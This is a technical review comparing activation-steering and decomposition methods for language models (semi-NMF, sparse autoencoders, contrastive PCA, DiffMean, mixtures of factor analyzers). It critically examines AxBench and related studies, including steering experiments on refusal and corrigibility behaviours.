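The labels make the results for later layers hard to interpret. For those layers, Shafran and colleagues multiply each direction by the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini then writes the label from the tokens with the highest and lowest logits. But adding a direction to the residual stream tends to raise the logits of those same top tokens. This is almost guaranteed after the last layer, where only a rescaling and the unembedding remain. A direction can therefore do well on the causal test if its top tokens are easy to describe, even if the model never uses that direction.

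Shafran and colleagues chose labels based on outputs because earlier work had found that they describe features in later layers better than labels based on inputs. They used these labels for every method, so the labels need not favour semi-NMF over SAEs. The labels do weaken the comparison with DiffMean, because GPT-4o mini apparently judged a DiffMean direction in these layers by the tokens it promotes rather than by the concept it was built to represent.

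In early layers, the labels come from the texts that activate a component, so successful steering there is better evidence of a causal role. Steering also damaged fluency most in those layers.

### The choice of settings and latents

Reporting the best of 14 combinations inflates the scores. If all 14 were equally good, and their measured averages differed only by sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best would exceed the true value by about 0.34 on average. The inflation applies to every method, so it affects the scores more than the ranking, unless some methods' scores vary more between settings.

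Drawing SAE latents at random gives a fair estimate of how well an average latent steers, but a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents contains many narrow ones. A latent for closing brackets in source code, for example, would be hard to express after the prompt "I think that". Semi-NMF learned only from well-formed English sentences, so its components are more likely to suit the prompt.

Someone who wants to steer towards a concept would also choose a suitable latent instead of drawing one at random. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that latents trained for reconstruction need not be causally useful, and cites methods that select latents for their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, and argues in its full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.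 That claim can hold even if random latents score low on average, since a user may need only a few good ones.

The detection and steering tests also used at most 400 semi-NMF components. Shafran and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave open whether the method scales to thousands of components. A larger semi-NMF dictionary would have to include rarer and narrower concepts, as the public SAEs do. That alone could lower its average steering score.

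### The missing PCA and ICA baselines

Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA because of earlier results, including those of Cunningham and colleagues. That reason is weaker now that *ICA Lens* has found ICA competitive with SAEs on probing. Barez and colleagues leave open whether ICA is just a simple baseline or could be improved substantially. They also cite a benchmark on which PCA beat SAEs in some localisation tasks, which test whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given variable.

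PCA would be an especially useful control. Semi-NMF reconstructs about as well as PCA without the step that keeps only the largest entries, so any advantage in steering must come from the directions it chooses and from restricting each one to about a hundred neurons. Keeping only the largest 1% of entries in each principal component would show how much that restriction helps steering without non-negative coefficients.

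Two simpler controls would also help. One is steering with k-means cluster averages, which might work just as well with about 40 tokens for each of 100 components. The other is comparing each component with its strongest neuron. Single neurons often promote a concept, so this would show what the rest of the group adds.

### Factorizing the dictionary again

Shafran and colleagues also used semi-NMF to study how components relate to one another. After finding $X \approx C_0D_0$, they treated the rows of $D_0$ as data and factorized them into a smaller number of components, $D_0 \approx C_1D_1$. Repeating this gives

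$$X \approx C_0\,C_1 \cdots C_L\,D_L .$$

They used 400, 200, 100 and 50 components at successive levels, then adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent to reduce the error of the whole product. The product $C_0C_1$ gives each token's weight on each second-level component, so they could label components at every level from the texts.

Shafran and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small with 200 sentences about units of time. Components for single days merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. Another component covered Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". This merging is the reverse of feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE corresponds to several latents of a larger one. They suggest that splitting may reflect how the model combines neurons and not just be a by-product of SAE training.

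The components for the seven days shared many of their strongest neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen components. The Saturday and Sunday components overlapped more with each other than with the weekday components.

### Amplifying the weekday neurons

To test whether these neurons affect the output, Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified selected groups of neurons. One group contained the neurons shared by all seven day components. The others contained the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows the changes in the logits of the day names:

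| Day | Its own logit, exclusive neurons amplified | Other days' logits, same neurons amplified | Its own logit, shared neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 | +5.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 | +5.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 | +5.4 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 | +5.8 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 | +6.0 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 | +5.4 |
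| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | +4.7 |

Each day's exclusive neurons raise that day's logit the most, and 40 of the 42 effects on other days' logits are negative. The two exceptions are between neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons also raising Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raising Sunday's.

Differences between logits matter more than the logits themselves, because a difference of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of one token relative to another by $e^\delta$. Tuesday's neurons raise the "Tuesday" logit by only 0.5, but they lower the other days' logits enough that the odds of "Tuesday" relative to any other day rise 15- to 45-fold. This is strong evidence that the exclusive neurons distinguish between days.

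The evidence that the shared neurons represent weekdays in general is weaker. Amplifying them raises all seven weekday logits by 4.7 to 6.0, but adding the same amount to every logit would leave the model's predictions unchanged. Measuring the logit changes for unrelated words would show whether they promote day names in particular. Amplifying a random group of neurons of the same size would be another useful control.

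### Is the hierarchy a property of the model?

Shafran and colleagues tested for the same pattern more broadly in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, such as a car and its tires. They factorized the activations into 500 components, then factorized those components into 200 "parents". They steered with each parent and each of its children separately, and measured coverage, the share of the children's ten most promoted tokens that are also among the parent's top 50.

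Coverage averaged 46% across 93 parents in Llama and 37% across 67 in Gemma. Pairing parents with random components instead gave 5% and 0%, respectively. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP and not an artefact of the factorization.

That conclusion is too strong. The factorization fits parents to reconstruct their children, so parent and child directions overlap by construction and should promote some of the same tokens. Random pairs have no such overlap built in. A fairer control would average a random group of components and measure how well the average covers that group's members.

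The children of one parent also had almost no top tokens in common. We would expect more overlap from the weekday example, since components that share neurons promoting all seven days should promote one another's days. The overlap measure appears to count only tokens common to all the children, so it could miss partial sharing. Even so, many parents may be closer to averages of several distinct components than to a core those components share.

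### Follow-up work in 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the steering comparison. In a survey, Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small-scale evaluations, but say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Geva co-wrote that survey, so it is not an independent assessment.

Other researchers have used the method to erase knowledge of a chosen concept from a model (*Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, 2026). They factorize MLP activations from texts about the concept together with neutral texts, identify the components specific to the concept, and edit the MLP weights to remove them. They also add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C^\top C$ in the dictionary update, which keeps the inverse stable if two components have nearly the same coefficients. Because the procedure starts from a known concept, it does not test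 whether semi-NMF can discover features nobody specified in advance.

The original group has moved on to a different decomposition at a much larger scale. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the residual stream's activation space into regions, using a mixture of factor analyzers. Each region has a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions of local variation, the rows of $W_k$, so an activation in that region is approximately

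$$x \approx \mu_k + zW_k ,$$

where $z$ contains ten local coordinates. Training starts from k-means. The group fitted mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations at each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Some regions cover a single word in varying contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as films or emotions. Steering moves an activation part of the way towards a region's centre, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$. This worked better than SAE latents in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high for concept and coherence. However, moving towards a centre also removes part of the original activation, which adding an SAE direction does not. The gain may therefore come partly from the steering method and not only from the decomposition.

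## Do contrastive principal components steer better than SAE latents?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested principal components and SAE latents on hundreds of concepts and found that principal components steered somewhat worse. DiffMean, the supervised baseline in the semi-NMF experiments, beat both, and telling the model to include the concept worked far better than DiffMean. Later studies got much higher scores from SAE latents and from PCA by choosing the directions differently, but none compared the two.

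### From paired prompts to a direction

Researchers who use PCA for steering usually apply it to pairs of texts chosen to differ in one respect, not to ordinary text. A contrastive pair might be one question with two answers, one showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite. If the activations on the two texts are $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, their difference is $\delta_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$. DiffMean, also called contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages these differences. The PCA version takes their first principal component.

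In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe a related method called linear artificial tomography (LAT). They take texts that vary in some concept, such as honesty, and use a template to ask the model how much of the concept each text contains. They then record the activations and fit a linear model, typically by PCA on differences between activations. For behaviours, they compare prompts that call for the behaviour with reference prompts that don't. They mostly avoid labels, partly so that annotators' biases can't affect the result.

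"Contrastive PCA" also has an older meaning. In *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), it means finding directions in which a target dataset varies a lot and a background dataset varies little. The examples in the two datasets don't need to be paired.

All these methods start from texts about the concept. An SAE learns its latents without such texts, but finding the latent that represents the concept can then take just as many examples. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used 10,000 to 16,000 example texts for each of seven kinds of question to decide which latents to combine.

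### When PCA recovers the mean difference

Let the differences have mean $\mu$, written as a row, and covariance $\Sigma$. If we add the same vector $v$ to every negative activation, the average squared distance to its positive partner is

$$E\lVert \delta - v\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu - v\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma ,$$

which is smallest when $v = \mu$. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove this result and conclude that DiffMean is the optimal steering vector. It is optimal for matching activations, which need not produce the best text.

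Applied to the differences without centring, PCA diagonalises

$$E[\delta^\top \delta] = \mu^\top\mu + \Sigma .$$

Without centring, the first component points along $\mu$ if $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and no other eigenvector has a variance above $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ plus the variance along $\mu$. This is true, for example, when the differences vary equally in all directions. Centring subtracts $\mu$, so PCA then diagonalises $\Sigma$ alone. If every pair differed by the same vector, DiffMean would recover it, but the centred differences would all be zero and PCA would find no direction.

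Suppose the concept lies along the first of two axes, with $\mu = (1, 0)$ and $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 4)$. The large variance on the second axis might come from differences in answer length. Uncentred PCA diagonalises $\mathrm{diag}(1.1, 4)$ and picks the second axis, which is orthogonal to the concept. Centred PCA picks the same axis. DiffMean averages out most of this variation. With 100 pairs, its error along the second axis has a standard deviation of 0.2, so its cosine similarity with the concept is typically about 0.98.

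If the variance on the second axis were 0.5 instead of 4, uncentred PCA would find the concept and centred PCA would still miss it. The result can therefore depend on whether the software subtracts the mean. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) describes a version of LAT that centres the differences between correct and incorrect code before applying PCA. If every difference is taken in the same order, centring removes the average difference between correct and incorrect code.

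### Random order, random pairs and arbitrary signs

Randomising the order within each pair solves the centring problem. If half of the differences change sign at random, their mean becomes zero but $E[\delta^\top\delta]$ stays the same, so centred PCA gives the uncentred answer. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, includes a variant that has the same effect. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both activations, which gives $\delta_i/2$ and $-\delta_i/2$, and applies PCA to all of these vectors.

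Choosing the pairs themselves at random is a different matter. In *AxBench*, LAT pairs activations at random from the whole training set, so many pairs contain two positive or two negative texts. The difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single activation. Apart from a rescaling step, this form of LAT is therefore ordinary PCA on the pooled activations. If half the activations come from each group, their covariance is

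$$W + \tfrac14\,\mu^\top\mu ,$$

where $W$ is the covariance within the groups. The concept contributes only a quarter of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and $W$ includes every change of subject and wording from text to text. Matched pairs cancel much of that variation because both members share a prompt. The rescaling step divides each difference by its length, which mainly limits the influence of tokens with extreme activations.

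PCA also doesn't determine the sign of its direction, so adding the component might weaken the concept. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative texts onto the direction and reverses it if the positive texts have the lower average. This amounts to checking the sign of $v \cdot \mu$, which requires labels. When the PCA axis is orthogonal to the concept, as in the example, $v \cdot \mu$ is close to zero and its sign depends on sampling noise.

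### Seven behaviours in a Llama model

Im and Li compared the methods on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used seven sets of two-choice questions on behaviours such as refusing requests and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). All methods used the same pairs and steered the same layer. The table shows how often the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour, averaged over the seven behaviours.

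| Direction | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 75% | 18% |
| First component of the differences | 53% | 41% |
| First component of all activations | 53% | 45% |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 57% | 28% |

An effective direction should give a high percentage when added and a low one when subtracted. On refusal, the first principal component of the differences gave 64% in both cases. On corrigibility, a plot of the activations shows that PCA failed because the positive and negative activations differ along a direction almost orthogonal to the principal component, much as in the two-axis example.

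The comparison also confounds direction with strength. Im and Li scaled each principal component to length 1 but left the mean difference at its natural length, then multiplied each by at most 3. Even a well-chosen principal component might have done little at that strength. The corrigibility plot is better evidence against PCA than the accuracy figures, because it doesn't depend on length.

DiffMean was counterproductive on questions where the model already favoured the matching answer. Adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector represents the change from a negative activation to a positive one, which a positive activation doesn't need.

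### AxBench

*AxBench* covers the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for public SAE latents. GPT-4o mini generated 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model generated 72 ordinary responses.

In the detection test, each method scores new texts by how strongly they contain the concept. These scores are evaluated by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. A language model grades each reply from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For each concept and method, Wu and colleagues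 chose the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on the other five.

| Method | Data used to find the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | name of the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| DiffMean | texts with and without the concept, labelled | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | ordinary text, then the latent's existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | ordinary text, then the labelled texts to select a latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
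| LAT | random pairs of activations, unlabelled | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | only texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

SAE latents steered better than PCA and LAT at all four layers. Their lead was modest: in concept-by-concept comparisons, counting ties as half a win, PCA had a 43% win rate against the SAE and LAT had 46%. PCA and LAT may also have scored lower because their definitions don't determine the sign of the direction, and a reversed direction scores below 0.5 on detection and steers away from the concept.

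PCA had a more basic handicap: it used only texts with the concept and subtracted their mean, which removes whatever those texts have in common. It could then find the concept only through differences among the centered activations, such as those between words that express the concept and words that don't. Wu and colleagues report that adding the ordinary texts made no significant difference, as we would expect if $W$ is much larger than $\tfrac14\mu^\top\mu$.

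Good detection did not ensure good steering. Choosing the latent that best separated the labelled texts (SAE-A) raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. A linear probe scored 0.940 on detection, almost as high as DiffMean, but only 0.098 on steering, below PCA. One likely reason is that a probe is trained to detect a concept, so it can give weight to entries that only help to cancel noise. Adding those entries to an activation doesn't help express the concept.

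Taking the concepts from SAE labels exposed the SAEs to labelling errors, though it might seem to favour them. If Neuronpedia's label for a latent is wrong, the SAE has to steer towards a concept that the latent doesn't represent, while DiffMean can learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

### Selecting latents by their effect

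Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many latents mainly detect things in the input. When they strengthened a layer-8 latent that responds to the word "primary", the model eventually repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". When they strengthened a layer-22 latent that promotes the word "hair", the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

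Their output score tries to identify the second kind of latent in advance:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral prompt, such as "In my experience,", and strengthen the latent a great deal.
3. Take the listed token that now ranks highest. The score is close to 1 if that token is now almost certain to come next, and close to 0 if it remains unlikely.

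High output scores are mostly found in later layers, and latents with high scores rarely respond to the same tokens that they promote. Arad and colleagues removed latents with low scores from the *AxBench* concepts for Gemma-2-9B and reported a nearly threefold improvement over the original SAE results:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
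| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| DiffMean, as reported in *AxBench* | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Much of the improvement came before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun alone multiplied the score by 2.8, and the filter raised it by a further 21%. Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, or that the language model's grades may be unstable. At layer 20, the filter raised the score by 86%.

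Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the DiffMean score still covers all 500 concepts. The remaining latents strongly promote particular words, and concepts that a few words can express are probably easier for every method. Running DiffMean and PCA on the same reduced set would show how much of the improvement comes from the SAE rather than from easier concepts.

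### Finding better labels

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, starts from labels rather than latents, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users gave to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each latent and tag, it measures how well the latent's activity across a post predicts the tag. It drops rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and keeps the 50 best matches. It tests each match at 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions.

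On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored about 0.6 in *AxBench*. They still did worse than prompting, which also improved, possibly because the new labels are simpler. But latents nearly matched prompting when replies were scored only on how well they expressed the concept. With Neuronpedia's labels, latents had been well behind, so the new labels do seem to describe the latents' effects better.

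The two replies to *AxBench* disagree about whether the texts that activate a latent predict how well it steers. Arad and colleagues conclude that these texts have little predictive value. In *Steering LLMs?*, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, and latents chosen by their match with tagged posts steered better than random ones even under their original labels. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different properties of the input. Arad and colleagues checked whether a latent promotes the individual tokens that activate it, while *Steering LLMs?* checked whether it stays active through posts on one topic, which a latent for a single word such as "primary" would not do.

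The paper's title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which calls for caution because the SAE was tested on topics chosen for having a well-matched latent, while the DiffMean and LoRA scores come from the original *AxBench* concepts. *Steering LLMs?* also says that *AxBench* used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues chose it separately for each concept. The new study's tuning advantage was a finer search over more instructions.

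### PCA as a strong baseline

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues reported much better results for PCA in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026). They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on *AxBench* concepts, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and truthfulness. Results for two of the models are below, with *AxBench* on its usual scale from 0 to 2 and the other tests from 0 to 100. RepE is their version of Zou and colleagues' method.

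| Method | Qwen3-8B: *AxBench* | Personality | Emotion | Gemma-2-9B: *AxBench* | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.15 | 67.7 | 19.7 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| DiffMean | 0.41 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| RepE | 0.33 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| PCA | 0.49 | 81.2 | 63.1 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Prompting | 1.05 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |

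PCA beat DiffMean in four of these six comparisons. On Gemma's *AxBench* concepts, it was the best of the six existing steering methods tested.

Their own method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), combines DiffMean with the older kind of contrastive PCA. It measures all activations from the average of the class means. If $S_t$ is the second-moment matrix of the target concept and $\bar S$ the average matrix of the other classes, CCS computes the leading eigenvectors of

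$$S_t - r\,\bar S ,$$

where $r$ sets how strongly to penalise variation that the other classes share. It then projects the target's mean difference onto these eigenvectors. Suppose the target has $S_t = \mathrm{diag}(1.1, 4)$, as in the two-axis example, and the other classes have $\bar S = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 4)$. PCA would pick the second axis. With $r=1$, the difference is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$, so CCS picks the first, because the other classes vary just as much along the second.

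This also addresses DiffMean's main weakness, which is that the mean includes anything that consistently accompanies the concept in the examples. Xenos and colleagues tested this by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten concepts from a single group of topics. A mean difference without the projection then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its *AxBench* score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07 and kept 88% of its score. In the main experiment, CCS scored 0.84 on Gemma's *AxBench* concepts, still below prompting.

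### Why the rankings differ

The label "PCA" covers several different calculations in these studies, and they treat the mean difference differently:

| Study and name | What PCA is applied to | Treatment of the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Im and Li, "RepE" | differences within matched pairs | discarded if PCA centres them |
| Wu and colleagues, "PCA" | centred token activations from texts with the concept | discarded |
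| Wu and colleagues, "LAT" | differences between random tokens | kept at a quarter of its squared length |
| Xenos and colleagues, "RepE" | positive activations minus the negative mean | kept in full |
| Xenos and colleagues, "PCA" | centred average activations of texts with the concept | depends on how the components are combined |

The last version keeps several components, but steering requires a single vector. CCS gets one by projecting the mean difference onto its subspace. If the PCA baseline does the same, it is a filtered DiffMean, and we can infer little from its success about how well the first principal component steers on its own. Xenos and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before fitting, which removes much of the variation between tokens.

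These changes probably matter more than the different graders and instructions. At similar depths in Gemma-2-9B, PCA's score rose fourfold, from 0.13 in the original *AxBench* to 0.53 in the later study, while DiffMean's rose by half, from 0.32 to 0.48. The later PCA score is almost equal to the 0.546 of filtered SAE latents at layer 20, but the concepts and graders differ, so we can't conclude that the two methods steer equally well. Xenos and colleagues didn't test an SAE, and none of these studies tested ICA or semi-NMF.

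The behaviour being steered can also change the ranking. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single latents with the mean difference on Gemma-2 models. Steering with the mean difference made 98% of replies follow the JSON format, compared with 44% for the best latent. The two were close for writing in lower case, at 96% and 92%, and the latent did better on mathematical reasoning. The labels of the lower-case latents seemed unrelated to lower case, so a search by label would have missed them.

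### Why SAEs misread steering vectors

DiffMean steers well, but its vectors come with no explanation, so researchers have tried to interpret them by passing them through an SAE. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that this gives misleading answers. They made a corrigibility vector from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with a public SAE.

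The strongest latent for the steering vector, number 4888, had a coefficient of 95. Its coefficient was 89 for a vector of zeros, and most of the other top latents were also the same for both vectors. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's biases mostly determine the coefficients.

Lengthening the vector doesn't solve this. All ordinary activations share a component that points strongly away from latent 4888, and the SAE has learned a bias of about 86 to offset it. Subtracting one activation from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias.

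A second problem would remain even without biases. If the SAE describes the positive and negative activations by average coefficients $\bar c^{+}$ and $\bar c^{-}$, the steering vector is approximately

$$\mu \approx (\bar c^{+} - \bar c^{-})\,D ,$$

and these differences can be negative. Of the latents that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. Steering towards corrigibility therefore involves reducing about half of the relevant latents, but the encoder can only return zero for them.

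Cutting off negative coefficients can also make irrelevant latents look active. Latent 14004 is active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Latent 3517 is rarely active on either set, but its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. The steering vector therefore has a positive dot product with 3517, and the SAE's decomposition of the corrigibility vector includes 3517. An SAE's decomposition of a principal component likewise depends on the component's arbitrary sign, since $v$ and $-v$ activate different latents.

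These signs may also help explain why DiffMean often steers better than a single latent. The mean difference can strengthen some features while weakening others, whereas adding one latent's direction only strengthens that latent.

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the positive and negative activations separately, then subtracting the coefficients. The encoder then receives only normal activations, and the differences can be negative. But each difference contains the errors of two reconstructions. The description is reliable only if a vector rebuilt from it steers the model in the same way as the original.
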